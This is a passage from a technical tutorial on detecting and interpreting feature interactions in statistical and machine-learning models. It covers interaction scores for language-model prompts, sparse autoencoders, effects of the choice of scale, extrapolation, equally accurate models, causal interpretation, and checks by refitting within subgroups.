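Qin and colleagues summarize this with a score that divides the change in each interaction between the two templates by the interaction's average absolute size. The score is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every interaction changes sign. The most stable model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27. An interaction that keeps its sign would have to grow or shrink about 4.5-fold to reach that score. Interactions were more stable in larger models, in models fine-tuned on instructions, and when prompts included worked examples. They were also more stable in ordinary networks than in networks that send each input through only some of their parts.

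Lou and colleagues found that interactions between fewer words are more likely to be shared between models, and the second study found that they change less between templates. But the second study also weakens the first, because Lou and colleagues compared models on a single wording of each prompt. An interaction that appears in only one model might disappear from that model too if someone changed a few capital letters in the prompt.

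### Scores for longer prompts

Masking every combination of 300 words is impossible, so methods for longer texts rely on sparsity. *ProxySPEX* (2025) describes the model's output with Fourier coefficients, which measure the size of plus-and-minus patterns like XOR. When masked and unmasked words have equal weight, these patterns are the terms of the functional ANOVA. About 200 coefficients often described a model's behaviour almost as well as a much larger set did, including on sentiment tasks with 256 to 512 variables.

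Most interaction scores give a pair of words one number. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, give it two, one for each word's effect on the other's score. They take any method that scores single words, measure how one word's score changes when other words in the prompt are masked, and use Shapley values to divide those changes among the other words. In a medical prompt, they found that Google's Gemma 3 relied more on "pulmonary" when "embolism" was present, but less on "embolism" when "pulmonary" was present.

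Baniecki and colleagues' scores also keep interactions out of the single-word effects, unlike Integrated Hessians. For the function x1 + x1x2², Integrated Hessians assigns 4/9 of the interaction to x2 alone, while their method assigns none, since x2 has no effect when x1 is zero. They describe their language examples as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts, so it is too early to say how reliable the directions are.

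### Products of internal features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each active feature adds a fixed vector scaled by its strength, so the sum is an additive model of the activation. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) argue in *PolySAE* that such a model cannot represent a compound like "Starbucks" as a combination of "star" and "coffee". It either needs a separate feature for the company or treats the word like any text that mentions both stars and coffee.

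Their model, PolySAE, adds products of features:

activation ≈ b + Σ zi di + Σ zi zj bij + Σ zi zj zk cijk,

where zi is the strength of feature i and b, di, bij and cijk are vectors. The dictionary has 16,384 features, which form 134 million pairs. To keep this manageable, all the pairs share a small set of directions, and 64 are usually enough. For GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, the products add only about 3% to the number of parameters.

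As in the gene study, the product terms contain main effects as well as interactions, because feature strengths are never negative. With 64 features active at a time, the average feature is active in 0.4% of positions. If two such features were independent and either on or off, main effects would make up less than 1% of the variance of their product. The share is larger for features that often occur together.

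Koromilas and colleagues tested whether the products only reflect which features occur together. For each pair, they computed the length of its product vector from the trained weights and counted how often both features were active in a million texts. The correlation between length and count was 0.06, so PolySAE doesn't just give more weight to frequent pairs. Random weights would also have a correlation near zero, however, so the test can't show that the products are meaningful. The covariance between features in an ordinary sparse autoencoder had a correlation of 0.82 with the same counts, but this is a weak benchmark because covariance is itself calculated from how features vary together.

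More direct evidence comes from a language model's ratings of 70,000 feature pairs with noticeable products. The model scored 12% of them above 0.9 for matching the concept that the two features suggest together. PolySAE's individual features also predicted labels such as a text's topic about 8 percentage points better on average. However, PolySAE had lower reconstruction error than the ordinary autoencoder in only 3 of 12 comparisons. If the activations contained strong interactions that an additive dictionary misses, we would expect the products to reduce the error more often.

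The steering test also provides little evidence about the products, because it never used the product vector bij. Koromilas and colleagues added the vectors of two single features, such as "Canada" and "oil", to GPT-2's activations. When the vectors came from PolySAE, the model completed a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL". The intended word moved up the model's ranking in 71% of 324 tests, which supports the single-feature vectors.

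### Masks, odd prompts and scales

Crossing removes the correlation between inputs, but it creates prompts that people would hardly ever write. Of the 1,728 prompts about conferences, 408 name the same month at least twice. At layer 15, the A–B term had an average length of 7.4 when A and B were the same month and between 2.3 and 5.9 otherwise. Arora and colleagues kept these prompts when computing the terms, to keep the slots uncorrelated, but left them out of the main measurements. Masking creates a larger share of odd prompts. With ten words, all but 11 of the 1,024 versions are missing at least two words.

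The choice of mask also affects the result, because every effect is measured against it. Lou and colleagues replace a word with a vector that is supposed to carry no information, while Qin and colleagues use a special mask token for each model. Qin and colleagues argue that their mask avoids unfamiliar inputs, but a sentence with a gap in place of "green" is still unusual. Replacing "green" with "steady" would give a natural sentence and might give a different interaction. Baniecki and colleagues found that the choice of mask made little difference for models that match images with text, but this may not hold for language models.

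The output scale can create interactions too. Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives every token a raw score called a logit. Suppose there are only three tokens, all with a logit of 0. One word in the prompt raises the logit of the second token by 2, and another word raises the logit of the third by 2. Every logit is additive in the two words, but the log-odds of the first token are −0.69 with neither word, −2.13 with either one, and −2.69 with both. The interaction is −2.69 + 2.13 + 2.13 − 0.69, or about 0.87, even though the two words raise the logits of different tokens. Log-odds are a natural scale for a yes-or-no outcome, but with many possible tokens, a token's log-odds also depend on how the other tokens' logits combine.

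### Repeating the fit within one template or topic

In a subgroup refit for a language model, the analyst can use the template or the topic as the moderator and repeat the fit within each template or topic.

In a fully crossed design, a check that uses one of the slots as the moderator gives no new evidence. For example, if we measure the effect of B in the conference prompts with January in slot A, averaging over C, and subtract the effect of B over all the prompts, we get exactly the A–B term for January. New evidence has to come from something outside the original table, such as a different wording.

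Several studies have done something similar to refitting on subgroups. Arora and colleagues repeated their decomposition for each of the ten sets of names and dates, each topic and each model. Qin and colleagues extracted interactions separately under each template. Both studies repeated a fit that already included interactions, so they tested whether those interactions recur.

*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) comes closer to a subgroup refit. It uses one Shapley value per adjective to measure how adjectives in an instruction affect a model, and repeats the analysis under three templates. One template puts the instruction before the question, another puts it after, and the third asks the model to play an expert with the quality the adjective describes. But because Shapley values include interactions with other adjectives, they can change between templates even if the main effects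 do not. None of these three studies fits a purely additive model within each template and compares the main effects.

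## Why a correct split can still mislead

An analyst can follow the functional ANOVA conditions exactly and still draw a false conclusion. The split describes one fitted function, on one output scale, averaged over one set of input combinations. Changing any of these can create or remove an interaction. Even an interaction that persists across such changes may not mean that changing one variable in the real world would change the effect of another.

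### An interaction on one scale and none on another

Suppose a model outputs X1 · X2, and each variable is either 1 or 10. The four outputs are 1, 10, 10 and 100, so the rectangle test gives 100 + 1 − 10 − 10 = 81. The base-10 logarithms of the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the same test on them gives 2 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 0. The interaction disappears because log(X1X2) = log X1 + log X2. Likewise, if an insurer multiplies a base price by one factor for age and another for region, age and region interact in the price but have additive effects on its logarithm.

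The first section showed that two factors can add on the log-odds scale and still interact in the probabilities. The difference can be large, as when two factors each add 2 to log-odds that start at −4:

| Factors present | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 1.8% |
| Either one | −2 | 11.9% |
| Both | 0 | 50.0% |

The first factor raises the probability by 10 percentage points without the second and by 38 with it.

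Suppose a model adds a(x1) + b(x2) on the link scale, and a function g converts the total to a prediction. The mixed second derivative of the prediction is g″ · a′(x1) · b′(x2), so an interaction appears wherever g is curved and both variables have an effect. For log-odds, g″ = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), where p is the predicted probability. This is positive when p is below 50% and negative when it is above, so two factors that raise a risk seem to reinforce each other when the outcome is rare and to weaken each other when it is common.

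Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, simulated what happens when researchers ignore the scale. Their outcomes depended on two independent variables that did not interact on the scale used to generate the data. They fitted ordinary linear regressions with a product term to 10,000 data sets per condition, each with 250 to 1,000 cases. A test at the usual 5% level should find an interaction in 5% of the data sets, but it often found one far more frequently:

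| Outcome | What produces false interactions | Model that avoids them |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | The outcome is much more or less common than 50% | Logistic regression |
| Count | Both variables have sizeable effects | Poisson regression |
| Score with a floor | Many cases are at the floor | Tobit regression, which reads a score at the floor as "this low or lower" |
| Score with unequal steps | One point means much more at one end than at the other | None in general |

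Larger samples made the problem worse because the estimated interaction is biased, and more data only narrows the uncertainty around the wrong value. Correcting the standard errors does not remove this bias. In one condition with a yes-or-no outcome, where each variable had an effect of 1 on the log-odds, the test found too many interactions at every sample size once the probability for an average case exceeded 75%.

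Domingue and colleagues also point to a published study of genes, trauma and major depression. In its linear model, genetic risk had a larger effect on the probability of depression among people who had experienced trauma. In its logistic model, genetic risk had the same effect on the log-odds of depression in people with and without trauma.

But the steeper line is false only as a statement about log-odds. The difference in probabilities may be real and important. Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Issues With Interactions*, show this with simulated data on a mentoring programme meant to stop a company's employees from quitting. During the programme, a pandemic forces half of the staff to work remotely. Mentoring lowers the share who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among those on site. The reduction in percentage points is four times as large on site, but the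 log-odds fall by 1.46 for remote workers and only 0.59 on site.

To keep as many people as possible during the pandemic, the company should compare percentage points and mentor the on-site workers. After the pandemic, the on-site quitting rate may fall. If it falls to 4.5% and mentoring still lowers the log-odds by 0.59, the rate with mentoring will be 2.5%, compared with 1.1% for remote workers. The programme would then do more for remote workers. This forecast assumes that the effect on the log-odds stays the same when the starting risk changes, which the company would have to justify.

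Probabilities, counts or money are therefore the right scale for deciding whom to help at current levels of risk. Log-odds are better for choosing which terms to add to a logistic model, and for applying an effect to a group with a different starting risk if it is reasonable to assume that the effect in log-odds is the same in both groups. Logarithms suit quantities that multiply together, such as price factors.

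Psychologists usually interpret the interaction coefficient on the log-odds scale, while an editorial in the *American Sociological Review* told authors not to draw conclusions about interactions from it. Rohrer and Arslan prefer to choose the scale to suit the research question, and recommend reporting results on several scales when more than one is defensible, though readers may then get several answers. Only an interaction that reverses the direction of an effect is certain to appear on every scale.

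Test scores and ratings may have no natural scale. Some researchers have reported that the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged pupils grows fastest during the summer holidays. According to a 2019 study that Rohrer and Arslan cite, conclusions about the growth of such gaps depend on whether analysts use the number of correct answers or an estimate of ability. Models that use only the order of the scores may help, but they cannot show what counts as an equal step in ability.

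### Scores that depend on extrapolation

Take two yes-or-no variables that always agree. The outcome is 0 when both are 0 and 1 when both are 1. The rectangle test then gives

f(1, 1) + f(0, 0) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) = 1 − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1),

so the two combinations that never occur determine the whole interaction. A model that predicts 0.5 for both has no interaction. One that predicts 0 for both has learned AND, with a result of 1, and one that predicts 1 for both has learned OR, with a result of −1. All three fit the data perfectly.

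In real data, two variables rarely agree in every case, but an interaction score can still give too much weight to rare combinations of their values. If two yes-or-no variables agree in 90% of cases, a partial-dependence surface that weights all four combinations equally gives half the weight to the two in which the variables disagree, although those make up only 10% of the data.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, examined what a random forest predicts for such combinations. They generated an outcome from x1 and a little noise, then added an irrelevant variable, x2, that had a correlation of about 0.9 with x1. Where there were data, the forest's predictions depended almost entirely on x1. In the empty corners, where one variable is high and the other low, the predictions also changed with x2. Each tree predicts the average of one of the two nearest groups of cases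 for an empty corner, and different trees use different groups. The effect of x2 in the forest therefore depends on x1, an interaction that the true function does not have.

In a larger simulation with ten variables, Hooker and Mentch shuffled one variable at a time among the cases and measured how much the predictions worsened. Random forests and neural networks ranked two correlated variables above three independent ones with the same true coefficients. Linear regression ranked them correctly, but the true function was linear, so its extrapolations were right. This test measured the importance of single variables, but interaction scores based on partial dependence use the same kind of altered cases. Inglis and colleagues blame biased partial dependence for the false interaction they found between two correlated variables in a random forest.

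Hooker and Mentch recommend three alternatives:

- **Refit the model without the variable.** This avoids unrealistic inputs but takes another round of training for every variable. With 50 variables, testing every pair this way would take 1,225 more models.
- **Shuffle a variable only among cases with similar values of the others.** This requires an estimate of how the inputs depend on each other, which may itself be wrong.
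- **Distil the model into a simpler one.** The simpler model has to be flexible enough to capture the main effects.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes three further restrictions on shuffling to avoid creating unrealistic cases, such as retired children. One of them converts each variable to a bell-shaped scale, changes the values on that scale and converts them back, which keeps the new cases closer to the real ones. The paper reports that the restricted measures identify the important variables much better than unrestricted ones.

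Accumulated local effects also avoid combinations of feature values far from the data. But none of these methods can show what happens where there are no data. Answering a question about those combinations requires collecting cases there or justifying an assumption about them.

### Opposite interactions that cancel

Averaging over a third variable can hide an interaction, as it did for x1 · x2 · x3 earlier. For example, if two drugs strengthen each other in women and weaken each other equally in men, averaging over sex can make them appear not to interact.

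*REPID* (2022) gives the algebra. If a model contains the term β · x1 · x2 · x3, the partial-dependence surface for x1 and x2 contains β · x1 · x2 multiplied by the mean of x3. Let x1 and x2 be −1 or 1 for the absence or presence of each drug, let x3 be 1 for women and −1 for men, and let β be 1. The interaction energy is 1 within each sex, but the energy after averaging depends on who is in the data:

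| Share of women | Mean of x3 | Energy of the two drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.64 |

An analyst who looked only at pairs in the second group of patients would see just 4% of the energy found within each sex, and might dismiss the drug pair. The functional ANOVA puts the rest in the terms that involve sex. If there are equal numbers of men and women, and sex and the two drugs are independent, all of this energy is in the three-variable term.

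Friedman and Popescu's check of one variable against all the others would show that each drug interacts with something, but not which variables it interacts with. It takes far fewer calculations than testing every group of three. With 30 variables, testing every group of three would require 4,060 tables, compared with 435 for pairs. If each variable had 12 values, each table would also have 12 times as many cells, so the whole search would take about 112 times as many predictions.

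Another option is to plot one curve per patient, showing how the prediction changes as one variable changes and the others stay fixed. In the balanced example, the average curve for the first drug is flat, but half the individual curves rise and half fall. *REPID* looks for regions of the data in which such curves resemble each other, but a search that makes one split at a time can fail here. If half of each sex takes the second drug, splitting by sex alone or by the second drug alone still leaves equal numbers of rising and falling curves in each group, and the pattern appears only after both splits.

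### Equally accurate models that disagree

A Rashomon set is the set of models that predict almost as well as a chosen reference model. These models can contain different interactions. In housing data, for example, König and colleagues found that longitude and latitude together can replace a variable for proximity to the ocean. One model could therefore use a main effect of ocean proximity where another uses an interaction between longitude and latitude.

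Near copies of variables make such disagreement likely. Suppose the outcome is x1 · x2, where the two variables are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. If x3 is an exact copy of x1 and x4 an exact copy of x2, the model

a · x1x2 + b · x1x4 + c · x3x2 + d · x3x4

makes the same predictions for every case whenever a + b + c + d = 1. The data cannot determine the four coefficients, so the learning algorithm does. A penalty on the sum of their squares sets each to 1/4. Boosted trees give a similar result if they break ties at random, since x1 and x3 are equally useful at every split, as are x2 and x4. Each pair then has a quarter of the true coefficient and a sixteenth of the true energy.

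If x2 and x4 have a correlation of 0.9 instead of being exact copies, x1x2 alone is the best model, but not by much. Moving a share δ of its coefficient to x1x4 adds a mean squared error of δ² · 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2δ². Moving a tenth of the coefficient adds an error equal to 0.2% of the outcome's variance, and moving half adds 5%. Noise in a finite sample can easily hide the smaller error.

Gao and Sun trained XGBoost models on similar data. The false pairs were about a seventh as strong as the true one, and they reappeared in a second model trained on separate data. A neural network mostly avoided them. Repeating the training with the same algorithm is therefore a poor way to detect false pairs, because they come from the correlation and how the algorithm handles it, neither of which changes.

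*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) notes that even a unique decomposition describes only one fitted model and may differ for another. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, therefore propose reporting the range of an interaction's score across all good models. To compute the score, they replace both variables with random values, measure how much the model's error grows, and subtract the growth caused by replacing each variable separately.

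One study examined how much interactions vary among accurate models of the Broward County reoffending data. The researchers rescaled a trained neural network's inputs step by step and kept the versions whose error rose by no more than 0.05. The interaction score for age and race ranged from −0.0009 to 0.0021 in these models, so even its sign was uncertain. But when they retrained the network from different random starting points, the range was about 200 times narrower. The wide range shows that a determined search can find accurate models with different interactions, but not that two analysts who train the same kind of network would disagree that much.

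The score also does not isolate interactions. Suppose the additive model x1 + x2 predicts the outcome perfectly, and both variables have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The score under squared error is then 1.8, because the errors from replacing the two variables are correlated. Part of the range could therefore reflect changes in main effects.

Reporting a range has other drawbacks. Finding every good model is generally computationally intractable, so Li and colleagues have to sample, and a sample can miss the extremes. The range also depends on how much extra error the analyst tolerates. In *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, Li, Barnard and Deng try to reduce the work by selecting a small set of good models whose explanations differ as much as possible. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2023) look for statements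 about variable importance on which the good models agree. These statements are more dependable but leave some variables unranked.

### What an interaction term implies about cause

An interaction may remain on every reasonable scale, lie well within the data and appear in every good model, and still not be causal. One example is the link in the first section between hair colour and the effect of the blood pressure drug.

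An interaction can be spurious even after the analyst adjusts for the right variable, if the model includes that variable only as a main effect. Rohrer and Arslan simulate a randomized trial of a stress-reduction programme with 1,000 participants. The programme seems to improve well-being more in neurotic people, with an interaction coefficient of 0.38. Women in the simulation are more neurotic on average, but adding gender to the regression lowers the coefficient only to 0.33. Adding the interaction between gender and the programme as well lowers the neuroticism coefficient to −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The programme works better for women, and it seemed to work better for neurotic people only because they were more likely to be women.

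A main effect of gender lets average well-being differ between men and women, but it does not let the programme's effect differ by gender. A causal interpretation of a moderator therefore requires including interactions between the treatment and the moderator's possible confounders. Rohrer and Arslan cite a trial of mindfulness training for students in which the analysis controlled for gender and initial distress but left out their interactions with the training. The finding that the training helped neurotic students more may be correct as a description, but it does not show that neuroticism was the reason.

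This remedy can make the estimates unstable when it includes many interactions at once, and it does not address unmeasured confounders. A flexible model given all the variables does not solve the problem either, because it can divide an interaction between two correlated moderators, just as XGBoost divides one between near copies of a variable.

A purely statistical interaction can still be useful. If students with certain personalities adapt better to strict host countries, an exchange programme can use that to place them, whether or not personality is the cause. But the programme cannot conclude that changing a student's personality would help. Rohrer and Arslan suggest asking whether researchers would expect an intervention on the moderator to change the effect of the other variable. If the answer matters, the best evidence is an experiment that randomizes both variables.

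Even that experiment does not determine which scale to use. If the two factors in the example with baseline log-odds of −4 were randomized treatments, each would change the other's effect on the probability but not on the log-odds.

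## How to check an interaction by refitting within subgroups

Few analysts can run an experiment that randomizes both variables, but many have recorded outcomes that they did not use to train their model. They can check whether an interaction in the model also appears in those outcomes by refitting within subgroups. The calculation is short, but it gives misleading answers if analysts choose the subgroups after seeing the results or compare the wrong numbers.

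### The procedure

1. Write down the interaction that the model implies: the pair of variables, which of them is the moderator, the subgroup in which the other variable has the larger effect, and the size of the difference on the link scale.
2. Choose the moderator's cut points before looking at the outcomes.
3. Take data that played no part in training the model or picking the pair.
4. Fit the same simple model, with the same control variables, in each subgroup.
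5. Subtract one coefficient from the other, and divide the difference by its own standard error.
6. Compare the difference with the size from step 1 as well as with zero.
7. Repeat the check with another moderator, one that does not interact with the variable in the model.

The sizes in steps 1 and 5 should come from the same calculation. A simple way to get the size in step 1 is to fit the simple model to the black box's predictions within each subgroup, using the same cases that will later supply the outcomes. If the effect is curved and the subgroups cover different parts of the curve, the curvature will then affect both sets of slopes.

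Steps 2 and 3 protect against mistaking noise for an interaction. Someone who tries ten cut points and reports the largest difference between subgroups will often find a large one even in data with no interaction. Reusing the training data causes a similar problem. If one subgroup had a steep slope by chance, a flexible model probably learned it, and a refit on the same cases will show it again.

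Step 7 shows whether the procedure finds differences where the model has none. A large difference there may mean that the model missed an interaction. It may also come from something else, such as a curved effect or a standard error that is too small, in which case the first result is doubtful too.

### A worked example

Suppose a black-box model predicts pupils' exam results, and tutoring has a larger effect on its predictions for pupils under 12 than for older pupils. To check this interaction, we fit a straight line relating exam results to weekly hours of tutoring in each age group, using pupils who were not in the training data. All the numbers are invented. The z value is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level.

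| | Under 12 | 12 and over | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope in the black box's predictions | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Slope in the new outcomes | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Standard error | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| z | 3.33 | 1.33 | 1.41 |

Tutoring has a significant effect for the younger pupils and no significant effect for the older ones. Neither test compares the two groups, so these results alone don't show that age changes the effect. The difference between the two effects is 0.30 and its standard error is √(0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.21, so z is 0.30/0.21 = 1.41, with a p-value of about 0.16. The standard error formula assumes that cases in one group are unrelated to cases in the other, so it needs an adjustment if, for example, younger and older pupils share tutors.

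An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and overlook an interaction. Slopes of 0.90 and 0.40 with the same standard errors would both be significant, so the analyst might report only that tutoring works in both groups. But the slopes differ by 0.50, with a z of 2.36, which is evidence of an interaction.

The refit is inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.12 to 0.72, contains both zero and the predicted 0.40. Under step 6, we therefore don't read the result of 1.41 as evidence against the interaction. Even if the true difference were exactly 0.40, a test with these standard errors would reach significance only about 47% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 2.2 times as many pupils, which the analyst could have worked out before collecting the data.

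For step 7, suppose tutoring has the same effect in the black box for pupils in towns and in the countryside. If the refit gives slopes of 0.38 and 0.32, the difference of 0.06 is well within the noise, as expected. If the difference were 0.40, we would doubt any similar difference between the age groups.

A difference in effect between subgroups need not be caused by the variable that defines them, as with hair colour in VanderWeele's drug trial. Refitting by age could show that tutoring helps younger pupils more, but not that their age is the reason.

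### Separate refits as one regression

Fitting the two groups separately gives the same coefficients as one regression in which every variable interacts with the subgroup. Let G be 0 for younger and 1 for older pupils, x the hours of tutoring, and z a control variable such as family income:

y = a + bx + ez + G · (c + dx + fz)

This is a + bx + ez for younger pupils and (a + c) + (b + d)x + (e + f)z for older pupils. The younger pupils' squared errors depend only on a, b and e. The older pupils' squared errors depend on the three sums, which can take any values because c, d and f are free. Minimizing the total therefore minimizes each group's errors separately, and d is the difference between the two groups' slopes on x, −0.30 in the example.

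The same argument works for logistic regression, where the log-likelihood is also a sum over cases. It fails for boosted trees, which have no fixed list of coefficients to match. In ordinary regression, the standard errors from the single and separate fits can differ slightly, because the usual formula for a single regression assumes that outcomes are equally noisy in both groups.

Many analysts include the interaction between x and G but leave out the one between z and G. The results can then differ a lot from those of separate refits. Suppose x has the same effect in both groups, but the slope of z is 1 in the first and 3 in the second. The groups are equally large, and z rises by 0.5 on average when x rises by 1. A regression with one shared slope for z sets it to 2. This is 1 too high for the first group, which lowers the estimated slope of x there by 0.5. It is 1 too low for the second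 group, which raises the estimated slope of x by 0.5. The estimated slopes of x therefore differ by 1, although the true slopes are equal. A control variable without its own interaction also caused the problem in Rohrer and Arslan's stress-reduction example.

### Three bins for a continuous moderator

Researchers usually test a continuous moderator by adding its product with the treatment to a regression. This assumes that the effect changes by the same amount for every unit of the moderator. Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2018), in *How Much Should We Trust Estimates from Multiplicative Interaction Models?*, relax this assumption with a binning estimator. They divide the cases into thirds by the moderator X and estimate the effect of the treatment D at the median of each third, x1, x2 and x3, with one regression:

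Y = Σ Gj · [μj + αj D + ηj (X − xj) + βj (X − xj) D] + γZ + error

Gj is 1 for cases in bin j and 0 for the others. At the median of a bin, X − xj is zero, so αj is the effect of D there. The terms with ηj and βj let the outcome and the effect change with X within the bin. Without them, a small difference in X between the treated and untreated cases in a bin could distort the estimate. The control variables Z have the same slopes in all bins unless the analyst also interacts them with the bin indicators, so by default the model is not quite the same as three separate refits.

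In one of their simulations, X is spread evenly between −3 and 3, and the true effect of D is −5 + 2X², which is positive at both ends and negative in the middle. A regression with a product term estimates only a weak interaction, because the fall in the effect on one side cancels the rise on the other. At the medians of the three bins, −2, 0 and 2, the true effects are 3, −5 and 3. With enough data, the binning estimator gives about 3.7, −4.3 and 3.7. The small errors arise because it fits a straight line within each bin.

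Comparing only the lowest and highest bins would miss this interaction as well, since their effects are equal. With more than two subgroups, an analyst can test all the differences together. If the effects are bj with standard errors sj, and b̄ is their average weighted by 1/sj², the statistic is

Q = Σ (bj − b̄)² / sj².

If the true effects are equal across three independent subgroups, Q exceeds 5.99 in only 5% of samples. If each estimate had a standard error of 1, Q would be about 43.

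Hainmueller and colleagues applied their method to 46 interactions claimed in 22 articles from five leading political science journals. Among the cases with enough data for the test, the effects in the lowest and highest thirds differed significantly at the 5% level in about 30%. Raising the level to 10% increased that share only to 34%. A separate test rejected the straight-line assumption in about half the cases. Of the 41 interactions with enough data for every check, four had a significant difference between low and high, no sign of a bent relationship and no severe extrapolation.

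Finding no difference between the outer thirds does not prove that there is no interaction, for the reasons in the tutoring example, and other methodologists dispute the binning estimator. But the replications used the same data as the original articles, so any chance pattern behind a published interaction could help it pass again. A 30% pass rate is low given that advantage.

The individual cases are more informative than the totals. In a survey experiment on partisanship, the threat of losing an election made people angrier, and the effect was almost twice as large in the third of respondents with the strongest party identity as in the third with the weakest. The effect in the middle third fell about halfway between, as the original regression implied.

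An interaction reported from a field experiment in Vietnam did not hold up as well. The researchers publicized the performance of randomly chosen legislators and reported that those in provinces with many internet subscribers responded by asking fewer questions in parliament. None of the three binned effects was significant. Fewer than 10% of the legislators came from provinces with high internet use, and removing just four of them, less than 0.9% of the cases, flattened the slope of the original interaction.

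In another case, a comparison between subgroups was impossible. The original study examined whether UN Security Council approval of a military action raises public support for US foreign policy, and whether this effect depends on how close the Council's preferences are to those of the United States. Every approved action was in the lowest third of the closeness measure, so approved and unapproved actions could not be compared in the upper two thirds, and the published line there was entirely extrapolated.

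Analysts should therefore count the treated and untreated cases in every subgroup before fitting anything. If control variables matter, the requirement is stricter. *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects* (Liu, Liu and Xu, 2025) describes a method that compares treated and untreated cases with the same control values, then averages the differences within each subgroup, weighting each difference by how common its control values are. The method requires both treated and untreated cases at every combination of moderator and control values.

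### Boosted trees in four subgroups

The simple model in step 4 can be something other than a regression. Guo and Chang (2022), in *A Novel Algorithm to Estimate the Significance Level of a Feature Interaction*, refit boosted trees, using a method they call XGB-FI:

1. Train boosted trees on all the variables except the two in question, and record the typical prediction error.
2. Cut both variables at their medians, which divides the data into four subgroups.
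3. Train separate trees in each subgroup, again without the two variables, and average the four errors.
4. Divide this average by the error from step 1.
5. Repeat this for every pair of variables, and flag a pair if its ratio is unusually low. The cutoff is the lower quartile of all the ratios minus 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles, a common rule for outliers.

In simulations with 15 variables and 1,000 cases, the method flagged the one interacting pair in 23%, 77% and 94% of data sets, depending on the strength of the interaction. With 500 cases, it flagged the pair in 14%, 62% and 79%. Guo and Chang report that the method consistently found the interaction more often than a regression with a product term.

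However, the ratio does not isolate interactions, although Guo and Chang say that only the interaction makes its numerator differ from its denominator. Each subgroup also has its own average outcome, so splitting the data captures much of the main effects. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent yes-or-no variables, each is "yes" half the time, and the outcome is 3x1 + 3x2 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Without x1 and x2, the typical error is √5.5, or 2.35. Within each of the four subgroups it is 1, because x1 and x2 are constant there. The ratio is 0.43, which looks like a strong interaction even though the outcome is additive. If the outcome had only an interaction, with the same variance as the two main effects combined, the ratio would be the same.

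The paper's results show this problem. In a simulation without any interactions, the only pairs to reach the cutoff were the three formed from the variables with the strongest main effects. The detection rates are also hard to interpret, because Guo and Chang created interactions by raising the outcome when both variables were above their medians, which also strengthened both main effects.

Splitting on two variables also leaves some subgroups small. The two interacting variables had a correlation of 0.8, so only about 10% of cases were above the median on the first and below it on the second. With 500 cases, this subgroup has about 51 people, and the method reserves a fifth of them for testing. The average in step 3 weights this subgroup's error the same as the error of a subgroup four times as large.

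A subgroup refit avoids the main-effect problem by splitting the data on the moderator alone and comparing the other variable's effect between the subgroups. If the outcome is additive, as in 3x1 + 3x2 with x1 as the moderator, the effect of x2 is 3 in both subgroups, so the difference is zero.

### New cars of brand B12

We can arrange Gao and Sun's claim rates for the French policies, counted per policy-year, in a small table:

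| | New cars | Older cars |
|---|---|---|
| Brand B12 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Other brands | 0.10 to 0.19 | r |

The top row shows that new B12 cars have 5.6 times as many claims as older ones. This could be a main effect of vehicle age, if new cars of every brand had 5.6 times as many. The left column shows that new B12 cars have more claims than other new cars, which could be a main effect of brand. Only the fourth rate, r, can rule out both explanations, because the rectangle test needs all four cells. With brand as the moderator and claim rates on the log scale, the comparison is

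log(0.45/0.08) − log(rate for other new cars / r).

This is zero if r is between 0.10/5.6 and 0.19/5.6, or about 0.02 to 0.03. So there is no interaction on this scale only if older cars of other brands have less than half as many claims as older B12 cars. If r were 0.08, the same as for older B12 cars, new cars of other brands would have 1.3 to 2.4 times as many claims as older ones. The ratio of new to older cars' claims would then be 2.4 to 4.5 times as large for B12 as for the other brands.

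Predictions from two models suggest that the interaction is real. After Gao and Sun removed the main effects of age and brand, the cell for new B12 cars was +0.85 on the log scale in the first model, or 2.3 times the claim rate that the main effects imply. In the second model, trained on separate policies, the same cell was +0.70, or twice that implied rate. To test the interaction directly in the data, an insurer would compute all four rates from policies not used to find the pattern.

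The main effect of being new is also misleading here, because B12 accounts for 64% of the new cars in the portfolio. If all policies ran equally long, new cars would average 0.32 to 0.36 claims a year, although no other brand's new cars exceed 0.19.

For claim counts, the standard error of a log rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of claims. The standard error of the whole comparison is therefore

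√(1/n1 + 1/n2 + 1/n3 + 1/n4),

where n1 to n4 are the numbers of claims in the four cells. With 100 claims in each cell, it is 0.2, and an interaction that multiplies the rate by 2.3 would have a z of about 4. The smallest cell limits the precision, so millions of older cars cannot make up for a handful of claims among new ones. The simple formula also leaves out differences in who drives the cars. A regression for counts with driver age and region as controls, fitted separately to B12 and the other brands, would adjust for them.

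### Finding the subgroups automatically

In the examples so far, the analyst knew which moderator to use and roughly where to split it. When neither is obvious, an algorithm can search for subgroups in which the model behaves differently.

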